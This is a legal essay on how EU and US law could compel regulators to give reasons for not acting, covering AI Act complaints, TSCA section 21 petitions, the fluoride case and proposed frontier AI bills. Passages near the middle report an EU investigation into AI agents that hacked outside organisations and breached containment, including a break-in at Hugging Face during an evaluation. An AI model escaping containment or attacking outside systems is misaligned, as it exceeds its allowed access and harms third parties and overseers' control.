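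French courier firms had more success in *Ufex* (1999). They had complained that the French post office was unfairly supporting its own courier subsidiary, and the Commission rejected the complaint because the conduct had ended. The CJEU held that the Commission could not reject it for that reason alone, and also had to consider how serious the conduct had been and whether its effects continued. The lower court then annulled the rejection, but the Commission rejected the complaint again in 2004, and the firms lost their challenge to that decision. The passengers' group that challenged the FAA over aircraft seats was also refused a second time after winning in court.

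An employee of a German savings bank looked at a customer's data several times without permission, and the bank did not tell the customer. The customer complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, which examined the complaint and reported the outcome but took no action against the bank. The CJEU held in 2024 that an authority need not impose a fine or other corrective measure for every breach (summarised in the court's *Personal data protection*, 2024). *To act or not to act* (2024), by the law firm A&L Goodbody, lists the conditions for taking no action: the company has fully remedied the breach, it now complies, and inaction does not weaken enforcement.

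The customer could not secure a fine but had a right to an answer. Under the EU's data protection law, a complainant can go to a national court if the authority does not deal with the complaint, or does not report on its progress or outcome within three months. The complainant can also challenge the authority's decision.

### Complaints under the AI Act

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products on sale. The authority only has to take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, according to the current text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. During the negotiations, the Parliament proposed a right to go to court if an authority ignored a complaint, but the final Act does not include one. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced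 by Springlex, a legal documentation site, states that existing EU and national law already provides effective remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed. That may be true for someone rejected by a biased hiring system, but those remedies don't help a person worried about harm that has not yet happened.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It "may" use its powers after an Article 85 complaint about such a system. If it opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a non-compliance decision, it must close the proceedings with a published decision.

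This procedure does not cover the duties that matter most for frontier risk. Articles 53 to 55 place those duties on the developers of AI models, and the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints under those articles. A member of the public can complain that a chatbot breaks the rules for AI systems, but not that its developer failed to assess the systemic risks of the model behind it.

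Under Article 89(2), only "downstream providers", meaning companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models, have a right to complain about a breach of the model rules. They must give their names and explain why they qualify. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the company complained about can gain access to the file, which may deter a small firm from reporting its supplier. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) says that the Commission will examine the information it receives, but promises a reply only if a complaint is ineligible or outside the AI Office's remit, so a company with a valid complaint may hear nothing.

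Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* shows that this takes a majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes if every seat is filled. The Commission "may" then use its powers but does not have to, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. Neither provision requires the Commission to tell the panel why it has decided not to act.

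| Subject | Who may raise it | Duty to give reasons for doing nothing | Court review of inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member state's breach of EU law | Anyone | None that a court will enforce | No |
| A company's breach of competition law | Anyone with a legitimate interest | Yes | Yes, but deferential |
| Misuse of personal data | The person whose data it is | Yes | Yes, in national courts |
| An AI system supervised by the AI Office | Anyone | Only if the Office opens and closes proceedings | Unlikely for most complainants |
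| A general-purpose model | Downstream providers | Only if the Commission opens and closes proceedings | Possible but untested |
| A general-purpose model | The scientific panel, by majority | None | Very unlikely |

### Could anyone obtain a refusal that a court would review?

A downstream provider has the best chance among private complainants. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission "may" open proceedings against a model provider. If it does so because of a downstream provider's complaint and later wants to drop the case, it must let the complainant comment and then adopt a formal decision. The complainant could argue that this role in the procedure gives it standing to challenge the decision, as similar roles have done in competition and subsidy cases.

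If the Commission never opens proceedings, the provider could send a formal call to act under Article 265. The Commission would answer that the Act does not oblige it to respond to the complaint or open a case. The provider's best reply is that, as the court suggested in *Automec II*, the Commission has less freedom to avoid ruling on a complaint when nobody else can decide the matter. Automec could take BMW to an Italian court, but only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. I think this argument should succeed, at least in requiring a reasoned answer. It may well fail, though, because competition law sets out a procedure for rejecting complaints and the AI Act does not.

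A member state would avoid the problem of standing. Its market surveillance authority can ask the AI Office to act against an AI system, and under the July amendments the Office must say within four months whether it will act, or give its reasons for not doing so. The authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply. The government could then use Article 265, or, if the Commission refused, seek to have the refusal annulled. The government would still have to persuade the court that refusing to use an optional power is a reviewable decision, and that the Commission had made a serious error.

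Even mandatory wording in a law may not oblige the Commission to act. EU visa law says that the Commission "shall" suspend visa-free travel for a country that does not treat all EU citizens equally. The Parliament sued the Commission for not doing so for the United States. An adviser to the court, whose opinion is on BAILII, thought the Commission had ended the case by defining its position. In *Case C‑137/21* (2023), the CJEU ruled against the Parliament, holding that the Commission had some discretion and did not have to suspend visa-free travel.

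The AI Office has been active. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Office has asked both companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they have changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Act's scientific panel contributed some of the questions.

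This investigation could still end without a public explanation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The Commission can investigate before it formally opens proceedings, and it needs a closing decision only if it has opened them. If it privately concluded that the exemption applied, it might never have to defend that reading in court. Hugging Face can complain under Article 89(2) only if it qualifies as a downstream provider, not merely because it was a victim.

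EU citizens and residents can also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration, without having to show any injury. One member of the European Parliament complained about the code of practice for general-purpose models, which seemed to excuse some developers from the Act's requirement to record their energy use. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* says that she asked the Commission to address this concern and to explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the code. The Ombudsman cannot annul a decision or order the Commission to act, but for most people a complaint is the most realistic way to get an explanation.

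### The right that environmental groups have

EU environmental law offers a more direct route. Under the Aarhus Regulation, an environmental group can ask an EU institution for an internal review of a measure, or of a failure to adopt one, that may break environmental law. The group must be an independent non-profit organisation that has existed for more than two years and actively works on the subject. It has eight weeks to make its request. The institution must reply in writing, with reasons, within 16 weeks, or 22 in exceptional cases.

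The group can then challenge the reply in the EU courts. It does not have to pass the *Plaumann* test, because the institution addressed the reply to it. Since 2023, other members of the public have also been able to request a review. They must show either that the breach affects their own rights more directly than the general public's, or that there is a sufficient public interest and at least 4,000 people support the request. Those supporters must come from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each.

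The AI Act has no similar procedure, so an AI safety group cannot demand a reasoned reply about a model's systemic risks, however many people support it. An environmental group might use the Aarhus procedure over the energy records by arguing that this part of the AI Act counts as environmental law. But it would have to identify a measure the Commission was legally required to adopt, and most of the Commission's powers over models are optional. The Aarhus Regulation also excludes decisions about whether to bring infringement proceedings against a member state, so a group could not use it to avoid the ruling in *Star Fruit*.

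## How could an AI law require reasons for inaction?

EU lawmakers gave environmental groups a right to a reasoned reply that most other petitioners lack, and Congress created similar rights in two environmental statutes. The Toxic Substances Control Act and the Endangered Species Act both set deadlines for an agency to answer a petition and require it to publish its findings. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a judge may also decide the underlying scientific question without deferring to the agency. Petitioners have used both statutes for decades, so drafters of an AI law can see how such rights work and what goes wrong with them.

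### The right to a trial under section 21

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets EPA restrict or ban dangerous industrial chemicals. Under section 21, any person may petition EPA to start a rulemaking under the Act's main provisions. EPA has 90 days to decide. If it grants the petition, it must promptly begin the rulemaking. If it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, and the petitioner has 60 days to sue.

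If EPA doesn't answer within the 90 days, the petitioner can sue just as if EPA had refused, so nobody has to argue about the *TRAC* factors.

When the petition asks for a new rule, the petitioner can have a district judge consider it de novo, rather than just review whether EPA's reasons were rational. The petitioner must prove that the chemical more likely than not presents an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, the judge must decide this without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. If the petitioner succeeds, the judge must order EPA to start a rulemaking, though EPA still decides what to put in the rule. The judge may let EPA postpone the rulemaking if the agency lacks the resources and is already dealing with greater risks.

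### Ten years of litigation over fluoride

American water systems have added fluoride to drinking water since 1945 to protect teeth, and federal health officials recommend a concentration of 0.7 milligrams per litre. In November 2016, Food & Water Watch, other advocacy groups and several individuals petitioned EPA under section 21 to ban the practice, arguing that fluoride harms children's developing brains even at that level. EPA denied the petition in February 2017, within the 90-day deadline, because it thought the petitioners had not shown an unreasonable risk. They sued in San Francisco.

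Judge Edward Chen held a trial in 2020 but did not rule. He put the case on hold while the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, was finishing a review of the evidence on fluoride and IQ. Both sides later asked him to decide on the evidence from the first trial. He declined and held a second trial in early 2024. The program published its final review that August.

On 24 September 2024 Chen ruled for the petitioners. He took 4 milligrams per litre as a hazardous level because studies linked fluoride at that concentration to lower IQ. EPA normally treats an exposure as safe only if it is no more than a tenth of the hazardous level, because some people are more sensitive than others. That made the safe level 0.4 milligrams per litre, and the recommended concentration was nearly double that. Chen acknowledged he was not certain that fluoridated water injured anyone, but held that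 the Act required only an unreasonable risk of injury (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026, *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*).

The science was open to dispute because the federal review had linked IQ loss to higher levels of fluoride than most Americans drink, and it called for more research on lower levels. Chen let EPA choose its response but said it could not "ignore that risk". Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* notes that no court had previously ordered EPA to begin restricting a chemical after the agency denied a section 21 petition. The section was almost 48 years old, so de novo review had not led to many such orders.

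The Biden administration appealed in January 2025, three days before it left office. The Trump administration continued the appeal but challenged Judge Chen's procedure, not his findings on fluoride. It won on 21 May 2026, when the Ninth Circuit's *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) held that Chen had abused his discretion by "commandeering the case". In American courts the parties choose the evidence, and these parties had agreed not to use the unfinished federal review at the first trial. The appeal judges threw out the 2024 order and told Chen to decide again "based solely on the first trial record".

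The appeals court did not decide whether fluoride is dangerous, and its ruling sets no precedent. The ruling will still hurt the petitioners because, as E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* reports, Judge Chen can no longer consider the final federal review, on which he had relied heavily, or any study published between the two trials.

Chen also has to reconsider standing. EPA argues that the only plaintiff with a basis for standing lives where the water naturally contains fluoride, so a ban on adding more would not help. The plaintiffs asked the Ninth Circuit to clarify what evidence Chen may consider on this point, according to Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) shows that Justice Kagan gave them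 until 18 October to ask the Court to hear the case. The May ruling freed EPA from the order to begin a rulemaking, so ten years after the petition the agency has no court-imposed duty to regulate fluoride under the Act.

The petitioners therefore got a published explanation in three months, but the court order came seven years and ten months after their petition and did not survive. The chlorpyrifos petitioners waited about as long just for a court to make EPA answer them. The fluoride suit also had effects outside court. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, after the federal review and Chen's ruling. In January 2026, EPA began a new review of the science that was not due until 2030.

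### Dated findings on endangered species

The Endangered Species Act relies on a series of deadlines and has no provision for a trial. Any interested person may petition the government to add a species to the protected list or remove one. For most species the decision falls to the Fish and Wildlife Service, part of the Interior Department, which takes these steps:

1. Within 90 days, where practicable, it decides whether the petition contains substantial information that the change may be warranted.
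2. If so, it studies the species and decides, within 12 months of receiving the petition, whether the change is warranted.
3. If the change is warranted, it proposes a rule and normally has a year to finish it.

At the second step the Service may also find that a listing is warranted but that more urgent listings prevent it from acting yet. Congress requires the Service, when it gives this answer, to show that it is making "expeditious progress" on the other species and to review the petition again every year. By contrast, when EPA told the coal mine petitioners that it was too busy, it said only that it might take up their request in the future.

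The Act expressly allows judicial review of a negative finding at either step, and of a finding that other species come first. Judges apply the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious standard, but they have more to examine than in most petition cases because the Service must answer a specific question and base its listing decision "solely" on scientific and commercial data about the species. It cannot refuse to list a species on the ground that listing would be expensive for landowners.

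The Service has often missed these deadlines. A petitioner can easily prove that twelve months have passed, so groups have filed many lawsuits over deadlines alone. In 2011 the Service settled with two of the most active groups and promised to decide on 251 species, some of which had been waiting for decades. The settlement cleared much of the backlog, but it also meant that a negotiation with litigants largely set the Service's timetable for several years.

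### What the law would need to contain

A duty to explain inaction has six main parts, and Congress could choose each of them separately for frontier AI.

| Part | Section 21 | Endangered Species Act | Choice for an AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a duty to regulate | A judge finds an unreasonable risk, or EPA does | The Service finds that a listing is warranted | Which danger obliges the agency to act |
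| Deadline | 90 days | 90 days, then 12 months | How long the agency has, and what happens if it is silent |
| Published reasons | Yes, for a denial | Yes, for each finding | Which questions the reasons must answer |
| Right to sue | Within 60 days, in a district court | After a negative finding or a missed deadline | Which court hears the case, and how soon |
| Standard of review | De novo for a new rule | Arbitrary-and-capricious | How far judges defer to the agency |
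| Protection of secrets | Separate rules on business information | Seldom important | How judges see classified evidence |

An AI law needs both a trigger and a deadline. Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act has a trigger but, as Scalia pointed out, no date by which EPA must decide. A petition with a deadline fills that gap by requiring the agency to reach a finding by a known date. The trigger must also create a duty specific enough for a court to enforce under *Norton*, such as a duty to decide within 12 months whether a described risk meets the statutory test.

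The FCC used a staff letter to dismiss the news distortion petition. As a precaution, an AI law could also provide that a staff denial counts as the agency's final decision, and that silence after the deadline counts as a denial.

Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement of standing, even by granting a broad right to sue. In May 2026 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge to EPA's alleged slowness in regulating plastics treated with fluorine gas, a process that creates the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS. The court said the environmental groups lacked standing (Bloomberg Law, *Groups Lack Standing in PFAS-from-Plastics Case, DC Circuit Says*, 2026), although their suit concerned the same Act that gives petitioners de novo review. An AI law that gave petitioners an express procedural right would still help a little, because it would strengthen their claim to the relaxed redressability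 test in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

### One refusal under three statutes

Suppose Congress has put an agency in charge of frontier AI. Hugging Face petitions it for a rule requiring outside experts to test a developer's isolation measures before the developer lets AI agents practise hacking. The agency refuses in two sentences, saying that the leading developers have already made voluntary agreements and that binding rules would weaken the country in its competition with China.

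If the statute provides only that the agency "may" issue safety rules, the refusal has a good chance of surviving. A judge would apply the deferential standard of *Massachusetts v. EPA*, and the statute would not list the considerations the agency may rely on. Waiting for a while to see whether voluntary agreements work is rational, and an agency with such broad discretion may normally consider the effect on American industry. Hugging Face's best argument would be that the letter contains no facts. The agency did not explain whether the agreements cover isolation, whether companies are keeping them, or how a test before an evaluation would help China. A judge might send the letter back for those facts, as the D.C. Circuit did with the FAA's letter about aircraft seats, but the agency could then refuse again with a fuller explanation.

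If Congress copied section 202(a)(1), the law would provide that the agency "shall" set standards for any class of model that in its judgment may reasonably be expected to endanger public safety. The letter would then very probably fail, because its reasons resemble those the Supreme Court rejected in 2007 and do not address whether the models are dangerous.

The agency could make a stronger case in its letter for relying on the voluntary agreements than EPA could. An agreement that actually keeps AI agents isolated makes a break-in less likely, whereas a government programme to save energy did not change whether carbon dioxide was a pollutant. If the agency had auditors' reports showing that the agreements worked, it could conclude that the remaining danger was too small to meet the test, and a court would defer to that conclusion. The argument about China could not be repaired in the same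 way because, whatever its merits as policy, it has no bearing on whether an agent might escape. The agency might raise it later, when deciding how strict the standards should be and how soon they should apply.

Under a statute modelled on section 21, the agency would have to publish the letter within 90 days, but the letter would matter much less because Hugging Face could then ask a judge to decide the question afresh. The company would have to prove that running such evaluations without outside tests presents an unreasonable risk. The judge would ignore competition with China, because it is not a matter of risk, but would hear evidence on how well the voluntary agreements worked.

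If Hugging Face won, the judge would order the agency to begin a rulemaking. That would be a much bigger victory than a remand, but much harder to win, because the company would carry the burden of proof on a disputed technical question. That burden would be even harder to meet for a petitioner who feared human extinction, because there is no earlier case to show a judge.

Section 21 also does little to improve explanations. A judge who decides afresh need not examine the agency's reasoning, so the agency loses little by writing a poor letter. A law meant mainly to make a regulator explain its inaction would do better to combine the mandatory wording of section 202(a)(1) with the Endangered Species Act's deadlines for findings. The agency would then have to decide by a fixed date whether the danger existed, and defend its answer on a record that a court could review in months rather than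 years.

### The bills before Congress

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents. The very largest developers would also have to hire licensed independent auditors. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports.

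The bill directs an under secretary of commerce to make rules on the minimum content of safety frameworks and on auditor licensing. Such a direction creates a discrete duty that a court could enforce under section 706(1).

After the first rules, petitioners would have only their ordinary APA rights unless the final text gave them more. Even those rights would be a large improvement, because someone worried about frontier models could at last petition an agency with clear authority to act. The bill would also let officials adjust its computing threshold by rule. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, an obvious petition would be to lower the threshold.

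Congress could take these rights away by exempting the new office from the APA, as it did for the Commerce Department's export controls, or by barring judicial review directly. Even if Congress did neither, the bill would leave a gap, because most of its duties fall on developers and, under *Chaney*, courts would not normally review an official's choice not to enforce them.

According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan released that draft on 4 June. The 269-page draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A fixed schedule lets outsiders see clearly whether someone has missed a deadline, but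 the government's response to a skipped audit would again be a matter of enforcement. House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, and Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems, and would forbid developers to deploy such a system without taking part. Because this is a firm statutory deadline, a court could readily enforce it. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced the same month, would let companies request exemptions from federal rules that hinder their AI products, and would require agencies to respond within a fixed period. If an agency missed its deadline, the White House science office would assume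 that it had no objection. People who want more regulation could reasonably ask for a similar deadline on their own requests.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Trahan's November plan for floor pre-emption is therefore meant for the next Congress.

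The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are already rewriting it, and they could add a right to reasons in two sentences. The first could require the under secretary to grant or deny any rulemaking petition within, say, 180 days and to publish a finding on the risk the petition describes. The second could treat a missed deadline as a denial. It is doubtful that Congress would accept even this, since the companies the bill covers would have good reason to oppose it.

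### Objections to a duty to explain

Bergeson and colleagues, whose law firm advises chemical companies, argue that section 21 lets petitioners set EPA's priorities. EPA normally takes 9 to 12 months to choose a chemical for study and another three to three and a half years to evaluate it. A successful petition skips both stages, about four years in total, and sends EPA straight to rulemaking. After the 2024 fluoride ruling, EPA would have had to write a rule about a risk it had "neither identified nor defined".

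This is a serious objection to section 21, but it applies mainly to the remedy. Bergeson and colleagues themselves propose that a successful petition should put a chemical at the start of EPA's evaluation process instead of the end. An AI law could likewise give a successful petitioner a proper study of the risk by a fixed date. It could also let the agency cite a lack of resources, like the finding that other species come first, provided the agency had to support the claim and return to the question. EU competition law already combines these aims, since the Commission may set priorities but must give complainants its reasons.

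The number of petitions would matter too. EPA deals with tens of thousands of chemicals, whereas the FRONTIER Act targets a "handful of companies," according to Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An AI agency might still receive many petitions, because language models have made it easy to write a long and plausible one. As in the first step under the Endangered Species Act, staff could quickly reject petitions without substantial evidence and save the full study for the rest.

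Companies would use the same rights. An AI developer could petition to weaken a testing rule and sue if the regulator refused. The Endangered Species Act lets landowners and state agencies petition to remove a species from the protected list. In 2020, Texas's land office won a case in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, over the Fish and Wildlife Service's refusal to consider removing the golden-cheeked warbler, a songbird. The court held that the Service had demanded more evidence than the law required at the first step.

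A rule's critics deserve reasons too, since the rule may turn out to be useless, but Congress doesn't have to treat every petition alike. Section 21 provides de novo review only for petitions to issue a rule, so a company that wants a rule amended or repealed gets ordinary deferential review. An AI law could keep that difference, which would partly offset the advantage companies have in establishing standing.

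Courts are slow, which is a harder problem. If Chen follows his instructions in the fluoride case, he will rule on evidence from 2020. A judge deciding an AI case on a six-year-old record would be considering systems that hardly anyone still used. Congress could shorten the process by sending challenges straight to an appeals court, which would review the agency's own file without a trial. It could also let either side ask to add important new evidence, so that a judge would not have to choose between relying on stale facts and taking over the case. Even with these changes, a decision would probably take a year or more, and developers would have released several new models by then. The main benefit of a deadline would come before any ruling, when the agency published its reasons and Congress, reporters and state officials could read them.

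An AI agency might also have to rely on secrets. If the NSA has found that a model can break into power stations, the government can't publish the details, and it may not want to admit that it has tested the model. Judges already handle such evidence when a foreign group challenges its designation as a terrorist organisation by the State Department. The D.C. Circuit hears these challenges, and the statute lets the government show classified information to the judges alone. An AI law could require a public explanation as full as security allows, with a classified supplement for the court.

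Review of the secret part would often be weak, because the petitioner could not answer evidence it never saw and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The public part would still be useful, since an agency can state, without describing how any model attacks a computer, whether it has made a finding of danger, which legal test it applied and whether it is relying on voluntary agreements. Under a statute like section 202(a)(1), a judge could reject the imaginary letter's argument about China as irrelevant without deciding whether it was true, and so without seeing classified evidence.
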